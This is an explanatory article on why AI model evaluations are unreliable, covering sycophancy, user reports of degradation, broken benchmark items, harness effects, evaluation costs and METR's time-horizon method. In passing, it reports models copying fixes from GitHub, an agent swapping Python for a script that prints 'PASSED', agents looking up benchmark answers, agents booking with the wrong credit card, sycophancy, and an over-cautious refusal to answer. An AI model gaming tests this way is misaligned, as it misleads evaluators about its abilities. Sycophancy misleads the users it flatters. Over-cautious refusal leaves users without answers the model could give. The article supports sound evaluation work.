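*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI judges. Asking them which answer better meets named criteria, rather than just which is better, makes them less likely to choose a confident wrong answer. The paper also recommends showing each pair in both orders and counting the result as a tie if the preference flips. People can do both, but listing "accuracy" as a criterion won't help a judge who can't check the facts.

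Flattery is harder to guard against, as OpenAI found when trial users approved of its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 newer models. They classed 44% of the original findings as expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But the tendency to praise what the user already likes had become stronger. Someone who tests a model by showing it a draft and saying they like it will learn little from its compliments. Testers who hide the model's name should probably also keep their opinions out of the prompt.

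### When the novelty wears off

Users can mistake a likeable style for intelligence until they get used to it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that a better personality is an easy way to game vibe checks, and guesses that this explains most of the affection for one version of Claude Sonnet. Research summaries written by the tool Deep Research also seemed dense and intelligent to Ruthenis at first, but that impression disappeared once Ruthenis learned to recognise the "AI slop underneath".

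That is only one person's account, but Morabito and colleagues' experiment gives a hint of the same thing. Even people who had read an accurate description rated their model slightly lower after using it for just one session.

*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes what happens after a model launches. For a week or two everyone seems to agree that the new model is incredible, and then the complaints start. Some users suspect the company of secretly cutting costs, while others think people are only noticing limitations the model always had. A user's impression that the model "has got worse" fits both explanations equally well.

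### Complaints that turned out to be right

Arguments of this kind go back at least to 2023, when users claimed that GPT-4 was getting worse. James Zou and two colleagues found that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that models change after release. But Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to tell whether such a model is getting better or worse overall.

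Two years later, users noticed a real fault before the company found it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, people began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August, and eventually found three bugs.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests from 5 August, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third, a fault in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips, could make the system discard the most probable next token.

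Anthropic missed the problem despite running benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and small trial releases. It blames noisy evaluations and says Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still end up correct. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

A benchmark can miss a problem that users notice. Suppose a model normally solves 60% of its tasks, and a bug ruins 0.8% of them completely. The score falls by about half a point, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points even on a test with 5,000 items. But the misrouting was "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and a few must have had many. The users who complained and the users who saw nothing wrong were both reporting accurately.

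#### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
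- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop.

This time the model hadn't changed. The faults were in the harness, so anyone who benchmarked the model through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code, but often a different version from the public one, and the company now wants more of them to use the exact public version.

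One user, Stella Laurenzo, had already audited Claude's behaviour by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but it describes closely matching symptoms. The files recorded Claude's earlier behaviour, so she didn't have to rely on memory.

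These cases don't mean that a wave of complaints is always right. In November 2026, Walker reported in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that readers had cast more than 1,200 votes in a poll, over 60% of them for the view that Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters chose to take part, and the site had already been covering complaints that Gemini was getting "dumber". Without the same poll for a model known not to have changed, it's hard to know whether 60% is a lot.

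### Measuring whether a model has changed

People can check such complaints by running the same test every day, but scores vary even when nothing else changes. In *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026), one model answered the same 150 mathematics problems ten times with identical settings, and its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs differed by three points or more, a gap that someone expecting a decline could easily have mistaken for one. When Arnob compared the runs item by item, no pair showed a significant change.

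GardenBench tests 16 models, most of them daily, with about a hundred everyday questions on subjects such as bird photographs, ciphers and transit maps. In the second half of August 2026, the models' ranking changed from day to day, but no model's score rose or fell steadily. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may be improving and degrading after release. But going by Arnob's result, an unchanged model would also produce ups and downs, so the models may not have changed.

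The July trial run by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues shows how little people can conclude from a few days of scores. GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and fell behind its rivals the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The researchers suggest that the changes may have made it worse, but OpenAI described them as improvements.

NinjaHawk took more care over noise in a project called LiveNerf. Two and a half days after Claude Opus 5.5 launched in September 2026, NinjaHawk gave the model 2,336 exam questions, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, which made those questions useless for detecting a small change. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions of intermediate difficulty as a fixed panel, which the model has answered every day since. NinjaHawk also set in advance the threshold for declaring a change.

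The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change came near the threshold. To find out what the panel could detect, NinjaHawk then made the model worse on purpose:

| Deliberate change | Accuracy, in points (± standard error) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort cut from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Reasoning effort cut from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
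| Older Opus 5 used instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | about −23% |

The panel couldn't reliably tell Opus 5.5 from its predecessor by accuracy. Over ten days, it can detect only a change of about 6.6 points or more. Its scores therefore might not have shown a cut to medium effort like the one Anthropic made in March, though the fall in output tokens probably would have. An audit of 80 panel questions also found eight answer keys that looked wrong and around 30 questions that were ambiguous.

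LiveNerf also keeps the version of Claude Code and its settings fixed. This is a sensible way to isolate the model, but the test would probably have missed all three of the 2026 changes, because they were changes to Claude Code or its settings. NinjaHawk accepts that the results don't show that people who report problems are imagining them. The results are decent evidence against a large decline in Opus 5.5 on exam questions, but provide little evidence about long coding sessions.

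### Impressions worth trusting

People are good at judging the output in front of them. They can spot Thai characters in an English answer, notice that a model has lost the context of its task, and say which of two drafts they would rather send. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal benchmark results. Lambert thinks people learned which suited them by using both and noticing how each behaved over long tasks.

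People do much worse when the judgement depends on a comparison they can't see. The developers in the METR study couldn't see the same task done without AI. A user who thinks a model has declined since last month usually has no record of last month's answers, and someone who knows a model's name can't find out what they would have thought of its answers without knowing the name.

Blinding supplies that last comparison, at least partly. It works less well for regular users, who may recognise a model from its style. Written criteria help because a judge's standards can drift towards whatever the latest answer does well. Haldar advises collecting a few dozen typical inputs and writing down the properties a good answer should have, instead of one perfect answer for each. People who also save the outputs can revisit them when a model seems to have got worse.

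Of these habits, only recording predictions could have exposed the METR developers' mistake, and only because METR also decided at random when they could use AI. A team could copy the method by predicting how long each job would take with and without AI, flipping a coin to decide whether to use it, and logging the actual time. But even with 246 tasks, METR's confidence interval was nearly 40 percentage points wide. At five jobs a week, a team would need almost a year to match that sample, and by then it would probably be using a different model.

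## Why good tests are hard to build and run at speed

Structured tests can have faults that take a long time to find. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI reported, in February 2026, that many of its hardest items reject correct answers. By then, developers had published scores on it in many model launches.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained bad problems. Experienced software engineers went through 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewing each one independently, and OpenAI kept 500 that looked sound. Scores rose quickly at first, but later the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models had reached their limits or something was wrong with the remaining problems.

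OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests require the code to be written in one particular way. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description never mentions. The remaining seven have assorted faults.

One item comes from a bug report for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagram-drawing feature take account of type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of data a function expects. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports the function by name at the start. A model that fixes the bug correctly but calls its function something else fails the item, because the test file crashes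 before testing anything.

An item from the mathematics library SymPy fails good patches for a different reason. The project's maintainers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests cover all three, but the item describes only the last. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, where such faults are likely to be more common. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, still well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5 to 10%. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, so the true share could be higher.

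These items can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores, because a model that saw the human fix during training may pass tests that other models fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An equally good programmer who didn't know about the parameter would probably have failed.

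The later top score of 93.9% supports the same conclusion. On 500 items, it leaves about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 items that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Some of those passes may have been good guesses, but it's hard to believe they all were.

OpenAI also tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each item and 15 turns to try to get another model to reproduce them. Given only an item's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for Django's username bug, including the new pattern and the exact line numbers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced other fixes in similar detail. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, it could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check for leaks and people review the published examples. These examples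 show that the models had memorised some items, but OpenAI did not say how many.

### The replacement needed repairs too

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, mostly in the same ways as those in SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew the recommendation.

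In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark, fixing 391 of its 731 tasks and removing 89. More than half of the fixes, 228, were to the grading software or the computer environment rather than the wording of the task. For example, the grader for some projects ran every test in the project when it needed only a few, and sometimes ran out of memory. The model then failed the task even if its code was correct.

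To check a repaired description, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original nor the human fix try to solve the task from the new text alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Nobody working that way would have guessed `get_annotation`, so the check would very likely have caught the Pylint fault.

They also found that models could pass without doing the work. One leading model had copied the human fix from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still passed only 237 of those once the researchers blocked the site. Their own scripted agent replaced the Python program on the test machine with a script that printed "PASSED", and got full marks without editing any of the project's code. Version 2 lets the agent contact only the model during the work, then applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the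 project and grades it there.

When the repaired version came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of its 642 tasks (99.4%). Broken tasks probably accounted for much of the gap between top scores and 100% on the old version. Version 2 still separates weaker models, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also offer a harder subset, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it has only 51 tasks, so each is worth about two percentage points.

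### Questions that few people can check

A competent programmer can spot a bad coding test in an hour or two. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is harder to audit because checking a question about an obscure enzyme may take a specialist in that enzyme. Its creators offered a $500,000 prize pool for questions and accepted only those that leading models got wrong. This filter kept out easy questions but let in ones with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered them correctly was marked wrong. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

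The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* linked this hasty review to the errors FutureHouse found in July 2025. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis, and published a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

The exam's organisers responded with their own checks. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with 18% in a follow-up on biology, chemistry and health. With only one reviewer per question, the figure would have been 25%. Part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many people review each question and how they settle disagreements. But even at 15.4%, experts dispute nearly one answer in six on an exam that developers use to compare models a few points apart. The organisers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep updating.

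In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the experts disagreed or the team lacked the right specialist. The defects they list include faulty notation as well as wrong answers, so the 73% of questions they revised or left uncertain is not the share that was wrong.

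Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they make up about a quarter of the exam, which is close to the other estimates.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models tested on the exam. They also had AI models attempt each question eight times and treated disagreement with the answer key as a sign of a possible error. Human experts made the final decisions, but focusing on the questions models get "wrong" will tend to find the errors that lower models' scores and miss wrong answers in the key that models happen to share.

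### The same model under different conditions

Even if every test item is perfect, a score depends on the harness, which controls how much of its earlier work the model can see and what happens after a badly formed command. A model that can't see which files it has already read will waste its budget reading them again. A harness that retries after a lost connection will complete some runs that a stricter one would record as failures.

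The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That is a difference of 9.5 points, and researchers often present a gain of two to four points as a meaningful advance. Using more computation doesn't always raise the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which the same model read 257 million input tokens in one harness and 3.9 million in another, and scored 5.7 points higher with the smaller number.

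However, some later measurements found much smaller effects. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, ran nine models in several harnesses. The average effect of a harness was less than one point in either direction, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. Most harness effects were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which covers scientific work, found that the same harness helped some models and hurt others.

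Some of the largest score gaps probably come from faulty connections between a harness and a test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the lower score couldn't tell that the adapter, rather than the model, accounted for the missing 54 points.

Chance also makes scores uncertain. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, draws on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and finds that a score from a single run could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used.

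#### Memory and time limits

The computer a model works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's results on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ranking. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computer system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off workspace with a set amount of memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench lists a recommended amount for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the official ranking used a more lenient system. The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount to no limit.

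Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut system errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the runs that avoided these errors still failed the task. Above that level, the extra memory began to help the model solve tasks. With no limit, the model scored six points higher than under the strict limit.

One task requires fitting a statistical model to data. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-science tools, which works if memory is plentiful. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The limit therefore determines whether the task favours writing code that needs little memory or making good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable things to test,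 but readers need to know which one the evaluator chose.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and hasn't tested others rigorously.

Time limits can have a similar effect. If a company's servers are busy, its model responds more slowly and may run out of time on a task it could have finished. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, though they hadn't measured this. They advise readers to be sceptical of any lead below three points on such tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

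Sometimes part of a test doesn't run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. If the missing 23 were unusually hard or easy, leaving them out could have moved the score by a few points.

#### Four launches in one week

These differences led to a dispute in the first week of September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models. Each company published a score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark released in May. According to VentureBeat, DeepSWE distinguished between models much better than SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

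The launch scores were 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026) argues in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these scores can't be used to rank the models, because the companies tested their models under different and only partly disclosed conditions.

The companies also compiled their tables of rivals' results from published scores. Google and Meta said they took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public ranking. OpenAI's table repeated whole blocks of Anthropic's figures on other tests. Marie doesn't object to quoting a published score obtained under the same conditions. The problem arises when a company runs its own new model with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, then compares the result with an older score that a rival got with a less favorable setup.

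Some of the scores in circulation could not have come from the same test conditions:

| Test | Model | Score published by Anthropic | Score published by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic and Meta both rank Claude Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, but they report different scores. Someone who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta would conclude that the OpenAI model led by nearly 20 points.

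Marie doesn't show that any company set out to mislead. The pace of the launches may be enough to explain why developers copy rivals' published figures. A developer finishing its own announcement has at most a few days to test a rival's new model, but it can copy the rival's figure in a minute.

### What a careful evaluation costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents from many developers in a common system, gives an idea of what better testing would require. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The computing cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same harness.

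A single newer benchmark can cost almost as much. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests agents on earth science and natural hazards, lists costs of $3,272 for Claude Fable 5, $1,109 for GPT-5.6 Terra and $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and one through a version with images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Running that model through the version with images five times, to average out the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, would cost over $11,000. Large developers can afford this, but a university group that wants to test every major release probably can't.

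Labour is often the bigger obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one benchmark could take someone a full week, and that running it one task at a time could take several more. They wrote software to spread the runs over hundreds of virtual computers, which cut the running time from weeks to hours. They still had to deal with unannounced changes by AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, removed one setting from two of its models, which broke several harnesses.

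#### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues used AI to help inspect logs of every step the agents took on four of the benchmarks. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answer instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a customer would mind far more than an ordinary failure.

The logs also exposed mistakes by evaluators. One harness for an airline customer-service test had leaked test data to the models, so the team had to discard results it had already paid for. The instructions for another benchmark told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 followed this so strictly that it sometimes found the right information but declined to answer on the grounds that the information might be insufficient. Its low score on those questions was therefore partly a result of following a badly chosen instruction.

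Reading logs is one of the most useful things an evaluator can do, but the logs in this project totaled 2.5 billion tokens. No team of people could read that much between model releases, so the researchers needed AI to do most of the searching.

#### Paying people to write and take the test

Expert-written tasks cost more than most evaluation runs. Maintainers spent more than 6,000 hours on FrontierCode's tasks, which would cost more than $900,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its programmers. The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam comes to only $200 per question. Its five-minute limit on checking helped keep the review affordable.

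Many tests also need a human baseline, a record of how well people do on the same tasks. For the Remote Labor Index, this was $140,000 worth of finished freelance work. Evaluators can reuse a baseline for each new model. But if they repair or replace the tasks, they need new people to do them, so a test that takes people a long time is expensive to keep up to date.

### Remedies and the time they take

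**Checklists** are meant to prevent faults before a benchmark is released. BetterBench (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices, from defining the ability being tested to maintaining the benchmark after release. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tasks and graders for agents. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that a customer-service test counted empty responses as successes. Fixing the faults they found in a cybersecurity benchmark reduced its overestimate of models' performance by 33%.

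A checklist is worth using because it takes only days or weeks before release and no extra time for each new model. However, SWE-bench Verified would have passed a checklist question about whether experts reviewed every item, since three experts reviewed each one. Having someone solve each task blind is a better safeguard against tests that reject correct work, but it takes much longer.

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench deal with contamination by collecting **fresh items**, new bug reports that existing models can't have seen in training. But each batch can contain new faults like the one in the Pylint item, so it needs the same checks. Scores from different months are also hard to compare unless someone reruns the older models on the new items. Keeping a benchmark private avoids some of this work, but the one comparison of public and private benchmarks was too small to show that private ones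 last longer.

**Shared reporting rules** are the easiest remedy. Recording the harness, effort setting, number of attempts, and time and memory limits takes an hour or two if the evaluator does it during the run. Anthropic suggests publishing two memory figures for each task, the guaranteed amount and the limit at which the system shuts down the container. Reporting these details wouldn't make unlike scores comparable, but it would let readers see the mismatch. The details also have to appear next to the score. Google and Meta disclosed where their September comparisons came from, but in separate documents that few readers of a launch chart will open.

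**Third-party runs** go further, because one organisation can test every model under the same conditions. It can also fix some of a benchmark's problems. Epoch AI uses only the 484 SWE-bench Verified items that it has validated on its own system, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An outside tester that has already built its harness can finish a run within hours of a model's launch. It still has to choose between a plain harness and each maker's own product, the same choice that produced two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores. Testers also need to improve their harnesses from time to time, as Epoch AI did in February 2026, and then have to rerun older tests or add a warning to the results.

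Some researchers try to save time and money by estimating scores without running the whole test. *EarlyEval* describes how to predict from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed. *PACE* (2026) predicts agentic scores from a small selection of ordinary questions, at less than 1% of the full cost. Its average error is under four percentage points, and it puts two models in the right order about 85% of the time. That is good enough for a developer who wants to check quickly whether a training change has ruined the model. It is much less useful for comparing models with close scores, as in the week in September when three of the four DeepSWE scores were within two points of each other.

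#### AI that checks the tests

AI may help most with finding faulty items, which is the slowest job. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher reviewed their findings. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, while panels of five engineers marked 249. The agents were especially likely to miss tests that were too lenient. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

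Dan and colleagues had a similar experience when their last AI audits flagged 200 tasks and engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of them. The audits also missed most of the descriptions that left out something the tests required. The team repaired 119 of these, but only 25 of the repairs came from confirmed flags. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole set, and most were small additions such as an exact value or name. An evaluator who relied on AI checks alone would have removed some good tasks and kept many imperfect ones.

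AI can narrow the search enough to make human review manageable. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours in total judging all the flags, less than three working days each. At METR's rate, that would cost about $60,000. Such a review of a well-funded benchmark could therefore take a week or two, much less than the 18 months that passed before OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

Checks at launch might not find every flaw, however. Dan and colleagues cite an argument by Nadgir and colleagues that many flaws appear only when models are strong enough to run into them. When a model can't solve a task at all, its failures look the same whether or not the test is fair. Evaluators can't see a test reject correct patches until models write some, and by then the benchmark may be close to saturation. Someone therefore has to keep paying for checks after the launch publicity is over, when a new benchmark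 would attract more attention.

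## What evaluators do when models outgrow the tests

Repairing a test keeps it fair but doesn't make it harder. METR, the research group that ran the developer trial, faced this problem for much of 2026. Its time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress, and by spring the best models could do most of the tasks used to calculate it. METR warned readers not to trust its highest numbers and began writing longer tasks. It also had its staff judge work that a program can't score.

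### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has to find out how long each task takes a person before it can find the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to finish as quickly as possible.

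*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of a single very slow one. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2 hours 30 minutes, while the ordinary average is 3 hours 40 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

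The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

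The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model doesn't solve every task below its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR timed people who were new to each project, so a "two-hour task" might take the project's regular maintainer much less time.

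### Why long horizons are hard to pin down

The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate drops to 50%.

Suppose one model has a horizon of 12 hours and another has a horizon of 24. Both have a slope of 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The formula predicts these success rates:

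| Human time for the task | Model with a 12-hour horizon | Model with a 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 56% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 47% |

The second model's horizon is twice as long, but its success rate on 16-hour tasks is only ten points higher. METR's suite in early 2026 had five tasks of 16 hours or more, so the two models would differ by about half a task on those. On its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, they would differ by about three. If each task counts once as a pass or a fail, that three-task gap is about as large as the standard error of either model's score.

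Results on very short tasks can also change the estimated horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A steep curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a one-minute task. A few such failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as passes made the curve steeper.

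Using only the private tasks would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The model's especially strong performance on public tasks could also suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

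The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. One rough correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

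### How the models passed the suite

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how the organization expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the new suite also changed the estimates for models that hadn't changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster, and the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better but acknowledges that the two suites probably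 measure slightly different things.

The enlarged suite measured the best models well for only a few weeks. METR added Opus 4.6 in February. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The lower end of the interval is almost the same as METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Both models attempted the same tasks, so some of the errors cancel when comparing them. Opus 4.6 was very likely the better model, but the size of its lead is highly uncertain.

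Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought that was much too low, as she explains in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Part of her evidence was that AI agents had built browsers and compilers that were imperfect but would take a person weeks or months to make. Cotra also doubted that her colleagues could write suitable software tasks fast enough to measure the best models for the rest of the year.

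In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The model was still the latest point on the chart when Nguyen and Fithian examined it in October, although several stronger models had come out.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer tasks, but these are extremely expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. If two specialists completed each task, the work would take 3,200 hours in total and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That excludes the cost of writing the tasks, and some of the specialists would fail.

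Money alone won't solve the problem. Developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade. To keep such training from inflating scores on its tests, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones much richer companies use for training, according to a note for METR by one of the time horizon paper's main authors.

### The November update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The suite now included tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work.

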